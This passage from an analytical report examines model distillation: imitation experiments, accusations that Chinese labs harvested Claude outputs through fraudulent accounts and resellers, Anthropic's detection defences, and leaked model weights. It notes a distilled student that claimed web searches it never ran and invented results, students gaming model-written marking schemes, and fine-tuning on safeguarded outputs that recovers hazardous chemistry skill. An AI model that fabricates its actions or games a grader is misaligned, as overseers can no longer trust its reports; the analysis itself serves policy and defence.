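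A rival normally has only a model's text to train on. Services for closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude return that text but hide the probabilities the model gave each possible next token, as *SODA* (2026) points out. Anyone can compute those probabilities for an open-weight model, so publishing a model's weights also makes it easier to distil.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much less a student gains when it is trained on the teacher's text without the teacher's probabilities. The teacher, an open-weight model, solved an average of 56.5% of the problems across four sets of competition maths, and the student solved 15.6% before training. Training on the teacher's text raised the student's score to 17.3%, closing 4% of the gap. Two methods that used the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8% and 35.3%, closing 42% and 48% of the gap. The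 probabilities don't account for all of the difference, because in those methods the teacher also assessed text that the student had written, whereas the text-only student was trained on a fixed set of answers.

### Grading the student's attempts

A teacher can also act as an examiner. In reinforcement learning, the student answers the same question several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, compare each score r with those of the other attempts in its group:

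A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four attempts score 8, 6, 4 and 2, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the values of A are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the two attempts with positive values more likely and the other two less likely, and it pushes hardest on the attempts that scored 8 and 2.

A follower can train its model on a rival's outputs with access only to their text. One method in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* derives a marking scheme of 4 to 12 points from four of the teacher model's answers, then uses it to reward the student model's attempts. The student may learn to get high marks without answering well, and Guo and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely as training goes on when a model awards the marks. For maths and programming, they used fixed rules to check answers. A follower can do the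 same, and needs only difficult problems and a lot of computing for that stage, not a teacher.

### Style without knowledge in 2023

Alpaca, one of the best-known early imitation models, was trained on answers generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It and several similar models seemed to come close to ChatGPT for very little money. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

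In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights to imitate ChatGPT. They used up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on websites and chat servers, and didn't query OpenAI's service themselves. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

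But on tests with known answers, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitators did no better than the models they had started from, and training them on more conversations sometimes made them worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout. One imitator explained a machine-learning method in the same format as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong, an error that a crowd worker without training in the subject could easily miss.

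Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, the student model came close to ChatGPT on that kind of question. Starting from a larger model helped far more than collecting more conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models (the models before this kind of training) instead of relying on imitation. Open-weight developers have since built much better base models, so the finding that imitation adds little may no longer hold for them.

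### What the Shanghai students gained

Huang and colleagues ran two experiments, and only one of them used the 10,750 examples. They tested that student before and after training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, first set (experts' rating out of 100) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| General questions, second set (experts' rating out of 100) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Short factual questions in English | 10.6% | 10.4% |
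| General factual questions in Chinese | 69.1% | 62.7% |
| Questions containing a false hint | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| Safe answers on the WildSafety test | 92.0% | 86.5% |

The student had been trained only on maths, yet experts preferred its answers on planning and other general topics. This may partly be the effect seen in 2023, since longer, better organised answers tend to impress people. The student had no more factual knowledge than before, and it sometimes described web searches it had not run and made up the results. The fall in safety was 11 answers out of 200, so some of it could be chance.

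In the other experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, on tens of thousands of distilled answers. The student solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, against 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview. A difference of one problem means little, though the abstract presents it as outperforming o1-preview. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) also points out that the teacher was o1-mini, not o1-preview, and that o1-mini solved 21. Huang and colleagues give no score for the student before distillation, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from OpenAI's answers.

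Despite their own success with distillation, the researchers warn against relying on it. They argue that a distilled model can never surpass its teacher, and that a laboratory that relies on copying will neglect the research and computing equipment it needs to make its own advances. Imitators would then fall further behind the companies that invent. The researchers also worry about students who learn to write clever prompts instead of working from first principles, and about laboratories that distil without admitting it. They didn't test these warnings, since their experiments didn't follow any laboratory over time.

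### Reasoning traces

In January 2025, two projects got much larger gains by training on text that included the teacher's reasoning trace. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected traces from one of Google's Gemini models for 59,029 questions in *s1*. They discarded faulty examples, then any question that either of two smaller models could already answer. From the rest, they sampled across 50 subjects until they had 1,000 questions. Training on these questions and their traces took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips.

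Before training, the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems. After training, it solved 15, or 17 when the researchers made it think for longer. The teacher solved 18, so the student closed 70% to 90% of the gap, but the gap was only ten problems, so each one changes that figure by ten percentage points.

Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces ended in a correct answer, so the student model can't simply have memorised solutions. It more likely learned to work through a problem slowly and check itself, using mathematics it already knew. Choosing the 1,000 questions at random, or for length alone, gave much worse results, and training on all 59,000 was hardly better than training on the best 1,000.

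Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek worked on a larger scale, training Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from the company's own reasoning model, R1. They also gave a Qwen model with 32 billion weights more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to see whether it could do as well without a teacher. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size trained on R1's samples scored 72.6%, close to R1's 79.8%, and needed far less computing.

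That is the best evidence that copying can beat independent effort, at least for a small model. But a rival copying OpenAI or Anthropic would be worse off than DeepSeek was, because it could not read all of its teacher's reasoning. The gains were also uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%, but lost on graduate-level science questions, 33.8% to 49.9%.

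A student model can also learn to reason at length without learning when doing so is worthwhile. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the amount of reasoning that models do on a task with the time people take over it. The two matched less closely after models were distilled than before, and the distilled models didn't allocate their effort as their teacher, R1, did. This suggests that they copied the appearance of R1's reasoning more fully than the way R1 adjusts its reasoning to the task, though their answers may still be right.

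### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

Later experiments give some support to Huang and colleagues' ceiling, but show that a student can exceed it. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found that the teacher's ability capped what its student could reach. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a strong student learned maths from a smaller specialist, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the specialist's 51.8%. The student evidently already had ability that the training helped it use.

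A fast follower's model is usually weaker than the leader's at nearly everything, but it can still overtake it if the follower continues with reinforcement learning after distillation. DeepSeek left this step out of its distilled models, though it expected the step to improve them substantially. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, similarly argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps companies with less computing power catch up, but that a company which has caught up is better placed to overtake.

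For defenders, the main concern is how close a student model gets to the leader, because one that reaches 90% of the leader's level may already have a dangerous skill, even if it never improves further.

### What limits the gain

**The student's own ability.** Small models can't always learn from what a strong teacher writes. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that detailed traces from mid-level teachers worked even for smaller students, but the terse traces of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 didn't transfer reliably to students with fewer than about 300 billion weights. The paper suggests that the strongest models may skip steps that a small student can't fill in. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, so this problem would hold back a university group training a small model more than it would hold back Z.ai.

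Controlled comparisons support the explanation. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) used two equally accurate teachers, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. That teacher's student scored 56.9%, while the other's scored 59.0%. *TraceForge* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Its students all saw the same answers from an OpenAI model, but with different reasoning text attached. On two programming tests, they scored about 60% when that text resembled their own writing style, and 4% and 7% when it didn't. Scores that low suggest that the unfamiliar text damaged the students, so the gap may reflect the harm from badly matched traces more than the benefit of good ones.

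**Coverage of the prompts.** The student improves mostly on the subjects its prompts cover, as the Wikipedia experiment showed in 2023. To copy a leader's general ability, a follower therefore needs prompts from many fields, which costs more and makes the copying easier to notice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) also found several logic tasks on which distillation achieved little and a stronger teacher gave no consistent advantage.

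People post so many model answers online that a model can learn from a rival's outputs through ordinary web pages, which banning suspicious accounts would not prevent. Guo and colleagues found many answers generated by OpenAI's models among the web pages they used to train DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1. They say they didn't deliberately add such text during the final stage of that training.

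**Hidden reasoning.** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning traces or show summaries instead. This reduces what a rival can learn, perhaps considerably for difficult reasoning, but doesn't stop imitation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models provide. A rival can also reconstruct reasoning from a model's final answers. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), student models did better with this reconstructed reasoning than with the answers alone.

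Distillation doesn't reduce the computing power needed to train the base model. The 26 minutes of training in *s1* came on top of all the computing Alibaba had already used to train Qwen. Distillation also doesn't replace the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He also thinks Chinese laboratories could hire experts to write equivalent data, and that they distil mainly because it is much cheaper and easier. If he is right, cutting off their access to rivals' outputs would raise their costs and slow them somewhat, but would not stop their progress.

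It is unclear how much time a follower saves by training on a rival's outputs, because these experiments measure gains in test scores, not in months. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that data aimed at a particular weakness can help a lab catch up much faster, but that most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing text. The time saved probably varies by skill. A follower that already has a large model and plenty of chips may save months on a skill that the leader's answers demonstrate well, but almost no time on one that depends on long practice.

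### Whether dangerous skills pass over

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training open models on a safeguarded frontier model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between them and an unrestricted frontier model. The leader's refusals therefore don't fully prevent rivals from gaining dangerous capabilities by training on its model's outputs. But the 40% figure comes from an evaluation, and the laboratory trial with novices showed that a model's score can rise a lot before it makes much difference to what an untrained person can do.

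A company that distils a rival's model only to build a better coding assistant will probably also make its own model somewhat better at hacking, because programming and hacking overlap so much.

The student model gains the leader's skills without its safeguards, so it refuses only what its own developer has trained it to refuse. Even those refusals can weaken by accident. This may have happened in Shanghai, where the student gave more unsafe answers after training on maths alone.

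## Weighing the accusations of large-scale distillation and the defences against it

An accusation that one company copied another's model usually combines several claims: that somebody collected the model's answers in bulk, that this person worked for the accused company, that the company trained its own model on the answers, and that this training explains why its model is so good. The developer of the copied model can often show from its own logs that somebody collected answers. But it sees almost nothing of the rival's training, and it can't observe how well the rival would have done without the answers.

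### Anthropic's account of February 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported attempts to copy their models. According to TechInformed, OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) called Anthropic's report the most detailed of the three.

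According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

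Each account made about 690 exchanges on average, which would not look odd for a busy programmer. The pattern appeared across accounts, as variations on one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow skill.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and the servers involved, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own services. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, that metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's published product plans. This would be strong evidence, but Anthropic's post contains none of the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it.

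Some of the requests are hard to explain as ordinary use. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and to grade answers against a marking scheme, as a teacher model does in reinforcement learning. They also asked for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly asked Claude to program and use software tools, as millions of paying customers do, so the case against these two companies rests more on the volume and repetition of their requests.

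MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new Claude model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. A follower can therefore start learning from a model almost as soon as it comes out, but not while the developer limits access to its own staff or a few trusted customers. Holding a model back thus delays copying as well as direct misuse.

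### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. The newsletter Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. These figures may be too high, since a page and a half of text is only about 1,000 tokens. The table therefore uses 1,000 tokens per exchange as the low case and 25,000 as the high case, with an assumed price of $25 per million tokens.

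| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15–3.75 billion | $3,750–$94,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4–85 billion | $85,000–$2.1 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13–325 billion | $325,000–$8.1 million |
| Total | 16.55 million | 17–414 billion | $414,000–$10.3 million |

The companies may have paid much less. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that developers in China can buy Claude tokens for as little as 10% of the usual price. At that rate, the total would be between $41,000 and $1 million. Even the highest figure in the table is only a few per cent of what a leading model costs to develop.

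The amount of useful text is probably smaller than in the high case, because a programming agent usually resends the whole conversation at each step. MiniMax could still have collected a great deal. Interconnects compares the campaigns with the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to train Olmo 3, an open model that Interconnects' author helped to build. MiniMax's total is between two-thirds and 16 times that amount.

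DeepSeek's share is tiny by comparison. Interconnects expects it to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and guesses that a small team was experimenting. DeepSeek used more than five times as many samples from its own R1 to train its small distilled models. However, the *s1* experiment showed that a small volume can still produce a large gain in one subject.

The number of exchanges also doesn't match how well the models performed. MiniMax made 87 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet the open-weight models that did best on the cyber tests described earlier came from Z.ai and Moonshot. This is weak evidence that distillation isn't the main cause of progress, because the companies also differ in chips and staff, and any of them may have collected answers that Anthropic didn't notice or that came from other models.

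### The American government's case

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. He promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

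In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. Their joint statement, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accuses all six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

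The agencies go further than Anthropic did, calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone isn't enough to establish it. If "billions" means fewer than twenty billion, all six companies together took less text than Olmo 3's developers used for a single stage of training.

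Some details in the statement are questionable. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out, so it could have helped only with later versions. Two of the 18 entries on the Moonshot list are the same Google image model, under its official name and its nickname. Another is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These slips are a reason not to rely on the statement's finer details, but they don't show that the agencies are wrong about the collection.

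The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about six weeks at most to use the data. It could have done so in the last stages of training, but could hardly have built the base model with it.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. At $25 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have needed more than 22 billion tokens to add 10% to that figure. The omitted cost would be much larger if the agencies mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself.

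It is hard to tell how independent the government's case is of Anthropic's. Intelligence agencies have sources that companies lack, but Anthropic wrote in February that it was passing technical evidence to the authorities, so the agencies may partly be repeating what the companies told them. The agencies add that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its own software, so some of the 13 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax may have been ordinary work by its programmers.

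### What Chinese documents show

The best evidence from outside the American companies and government is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which The Straits Times published in November 2026. The Shanghai project that trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1 was one of many such projects. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. A 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate several AI agents on programming problems.

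Reuters also found specialist workers who prepare the material and companies that sell software to automate the process. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, although the government documents don't tell companies to use American models.

These records come from the people who did the training, so they are good evidence that the practice is common in China. They provide much less evidence about fraudulent accounts or the flagship models that trail the leaders by only a few months. The published examples mostly concern small, specialised models, and their authors openly named the American model they had used.

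### The replies

Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. When American officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times.

Defenders of the accused companies are right that distillation is a standard technique. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and The Straits Times notes that the technique is not illegal. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Using false accounts to get round a ban may be fraud even if the training is lawful. LawAI cautions that discussions of distillation often assume it is a form of theft. Unlike a thief who copies the weights, a company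 that distils a model has usually paid somebody for the answers and never holds the model itself.

American developers do similar things. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI has pointed out that Elon Musk admitted in court to using its models' output to train those of his company xAI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. The *s1* researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen on traces from Google's Gemini. American firms also build on Chinese open-weight models, though usually with the developer's permission. These examples weaken the moral case against the Chinese companies, but they don't settle whether those companies collected Claude's answers.

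### How much progress the copying explains

It is well established that Chinese developers have trained models on American models' answers. The claim that leading Chinese companies used false accounts to collect these answers on a large scale is also credible, although its details come mainly from the companies whose models were copied. It is less clear how much time this saved. The American agencies write that distillation leads to "significantly shorter AI development timelines", but they do not estimate how many months it saves.

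A US official quoted by The Straits Times said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the explanation they give. If distillation is the main reason, the US government can argue that its chip controls work and that copying merely hides their effect. Anthropic, which supports chip controls, made this argument in February. Chinese developers would prefer to credit their own engineers.

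Interconnects has less at stake and is more careful. It accepts that distillation can help a lot with particular skills, but doubts that it is crucial overall or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag. One reason is that a rival's answers can't replace the student model's own attempts in reinforcement learning, and generating those attempts uses most of the computing power at that stage. In many cases, researchers have also found that a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse.

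GLM-5.3 is the most important case for people defending computer networks, because it was the first open-weight model to complete dozens of working attacks on Chrome's flaws. Reports differ on what Anthropic accused Z.ai of doing. In the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the accusation is that Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. In the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, it is that Z.ai attempted to distil capabilities from Claude. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a separate accusation by the American security agencies that Z.ai had, by the middle of the year, used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning capabilities. Z.ai released GLM-5.3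 in August, so it may have been trained partly on those two models' outputs.

One way to check whether copying could explain GLM-5.3's skill is to run GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the same attack-building tests with their safeguards off. If GLM-5.3 did better than both, copying their answers could hardly be the whole explanation. Z.ai might have gained the rest through reinforcement learning, since a computer can check whether an attack works. If GLM-5.3 did somewhat worse than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, distillation would remain a plausible but unproven main cause.

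On current evidence, distillation probably saves followers some time on skills such as programming with software tools, where the leader is ahead and its answers show each step. The official's stronger claim may be true of some models, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

### Spoiling the answers or blocking the requests

A developer can try to stop a rival from collecting its model's answers, or make those answers less useful for training. Closing individual accounts has had limited success. American companies tightened access after DeepSeek's early distillation, but Chinese users and firms kept access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described by ASIS International.

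The American security agencies also recommend that developers make answers less useful to suspected copiers by showing them less of the model's reasoning, varying its style, or quietly switching them to a weaker model. Anthropic had already tried something similar when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, using hidden measures to alter the model's responses to suspected distillation. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations without their knowing, and Anthropic apologised, as WinBuzzer (2026) reports. Anthropic then switched to sending such requests openly to Claude Opus 4.8. This is fairer to honest users, but copiers can also see when they have been detected.

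In October, Anthropic described a broader set of measures that concentrate on Claude's reasoning traces, which are more valuable to a copier than its final answers. Anthropic restricts how those traces can move between accounts, uses classifiers (models trained to recognise certain kinds of request) to block attempts to extract them, and bans or limits persistent offenders. It also charges for some blocked requests, so repeated attempts cost money. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

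### How much the reported fall means

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests distillers now extract around 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before.

Anthropic counted the extraction on its own service, and KultureGeek points out that no independent auditor has confirmed the figures. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If copiers switched to methods it doesn't recognise, its count would fall even though they were still getting the data. They may also have moved to another company's models, which Anthropic's figures wouldn't show.

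Even if the number of traces a rival collects really fell by 99%, the rival wouldn't necessarily learn 99% less. In the *s1* experiment, training on 1,000 selected traces worked almost as well as training on all 59,000. A company that used to collect 59,000 traces on one subject would still get 5,900 after a 90% fall and 590 after a 99% fall. If it chose its questions well, it might lose little on that subject. Copying Claude's abilities across many subjects would take far more data, so the defences should hinder that more. Rivals can also learn something from the summaries and final answers that Claude still gives everyone.

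Anthropic says the classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Even at that rate, many of the requests they block could be legitimate, because legitimate requests greatly outnumber distillation attempts. Suppose that 1,000 in every million requests are distillation attempts and that the classifiers catch 99% of them. They would then block 990 attempts and up to 999 legitimate requests. About half of the blocked requests could come from innocent customers, some of whom might still be charged for them.

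Anthropic also gave up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, according to The Tribune. At $25 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $25 million, so the company probably believes the threat is real. Trillions of tokens is also far more than the 17 to 414 billion estimated for the February campaigns. Either the networks' traffic grew greatly, or much of what Anthropic refused came from resellers' ordinary customers.

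Just Security argues that companies' technical defences will not deter Chinese laboratories because they do not change the underlying incentives. According to Interconnects, fully restricting distillation is almost impossible as long as companies sell access to their best models. The defences could still lengthen the lag by making copying harder, even if some of it continues.

### What later lags could show

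If distillation saves followers much time and the defences work, open-weight models should fall further behind. The effect won't appear at once, because a model released in November 2026 may have learned from answers collected before the defences were in place. Models trained on data gathered after October will be more informative, and most of them will probably come out in 2027.

A longer average lag would not be enough to show that Anthropic's defences had worked, since Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to chips in the same autumn. A chip shortage should slow a company's progress in most skills, and especially its reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of computing. Better defences at Anthropic should slow the companies that relied most on Claude, mainly in programming and tool use, so if Anthropic's count is right, MiniMax should lose more ground than DeepSeek.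 Testers would need private questions so that developers couldn't hide the loss by training for public benchmarks.

The change would also have to be large, because estimates of the lag already range from two to ten months and a single strong release can move them. An effect of one month could easily go unnoticed. If the lag on programming grew by three months or more over several releases, and only for companies that had copied heavily, that would be good evidence that the defences had slowed those companies down.

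If the lag stayed the same, investigators would need to check whether the copying had really stopped. Outside auditors could compare extraction at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to see whether the copiers had just switched to another company's models. If extraction had fallen at all three companies and their Chinese rivals still kept pace, distillation had probably saved those rivals little time.

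## Reading the record of leaked and stolen weights and trade secrets

A company that distils a rival's model must train a new one, but someone who copies the weights gets the original with all its skills. Since 2022, people have published the weights of at least three restricted AI models without the developers' permission. None of the three was a frontier model, and no state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Most of the other known cases involve designs, source code or unauthorised use of a model.

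| Case | What outsiders got | How | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Weights and source code | Break-in | The company confirmed the break-in |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Designs of chips, systems and software | Employee | A federal court |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | Break-in | Press, citing unnamed insiders |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights | Probably an approved recipient | Meta acknowledged that people had tried to get round its approval process |
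| Mistral, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Employee of an early customer | The chief executive |
| xAI, 2025 | Allegedly source code and business plans | Departing staff | Nobody; xAI alleged it in court |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | A contractor's access and a guessed address | Press; Anthropic said it was investigating |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customers' data, possibly incomplete weights | Break-in | The company confirmed the break-in; reports differ on the weights |

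Distillation isn't in the table. The House Homeland Security Committee calls it "illicit extraction", but whether it counts as theft is disputed.

### How three models' weights became public

On 3 October 2022, NovelAI, an American subscription service, launched an image generator it had made by training Stable Diffusion further on anime pictures. Three days later someone broke into the company's code repositories, and the model's weights were soon circulating as a free download. This is the clearest known case of outsiders stealing weights. NovelAI mentioned software and source code in its notice to customers, but not weights, which may be why accounts of weight theft seldom include this case.

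People ran the leaked model at home and mixed it with other versions of Stable Diffusion. Two models with the same ancestor have the same structure, so a hobbyist can average them weight by weight. If a weight is 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in the other, an equal mix sets it to 0.6. The merged model often combines the styles of both. Many of the anime models shared later are thought to descend partly from NovelAI's.

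The theft from NovelAI did little to spread a new capability, since Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion six weeks earlier. There is no public evidence that haste let the intruder in. NovelAI had brought out its own version quickly, and a small company in a hurry may neglect security, but criminals also break into companies that take their time.

Meta's LLaMA language models leaked almost as fast. Meta announced them on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights, for non-commercial use only, to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The source was probably someone Meta had approved. Meta sent takedown notices to some sites that helped people find the files, but copies kept circulating.

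A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. It stored each of the model's roughly 7 billion weights in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which cut their total size from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. Stanford researchers then made Alpaca from the same model and published their data and code, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work. Anyone who did so didn't need to remove any refusals, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse requests.

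In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the risk that people would use LLaMA for fraud, malware and harassment. Their letter was mostly about potential misuse, and it is hard to find cases in which the leak clearly made a serious attack possible. OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, so LLaMA was well short of the frontier.

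Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the leaked model's successor, on 18 July, about four and a half months after the leak. If Meta would have released them on that date anyway, the leak gave the public a model of this kind about four and a half months early. The leak may also have persuaded Meta that restricting access was pointless, in which case it brought the release of Llama 2 forward.

Meta would quite possibly have shared LLaMA's weights with researchers on request even without a chatbot race, and sending them to many outsiders would still have made a leak likely. Meta announced LLaMA three months after ChatGPT came out, which suggests race pressure, but it had already offered its largest OPT language model to researchers in the same way in May 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT.

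The link to competition is better documented for Mistral, the French AI company. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mensch said that Mistral had finished the main training on 27 September 2023, the day it released its first public model, so the customer had the finished model for at most about four months before the leak.

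Users converted the compressed file back into a format they could train, then adapted it and merged it with other models. Mensch didn't demand the file's removal, but suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit Mistral. A watermark may help a company identify which customer leaked a file and so deter future leaks, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the leaked copies.

Mensch said that Mistral had retrained Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. Mistral was less than a year old and competing with much larger companies, so its rush to win business probably contributed to the leak. But some customers want to run a model on their own machines even when there is little competition, and each of those customers then has a copy that an employee can take.

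The chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients, just as the chance of a release rises with the number of developers. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients, 39% with 50 and over 99% with 500. A developer that sends weights to hundreds of outsiders should therefore expect them to leak.

Two of these three models became public within a week of the first outside access, and the third within months. If the same happened to a frontier model with a dangerous skill, the usual lag of several months between closed and open-weight models would give defenders no protection. But the developers of today's most capable closed models don't normally send the weights to researchers or customers, so the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu are a poor guide to how often a frontier model will leak.

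### The Google engineer

The best-documented case is a theft of designs. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a custom networking card, and the software that runs thousands of chips as one supercomputer.

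Ding made his first upload on 21 May 2022, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google discovered the uploads in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first. By then Ding had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and was its chief executive. Prosecutors also said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge to make it seem that he was at the office.

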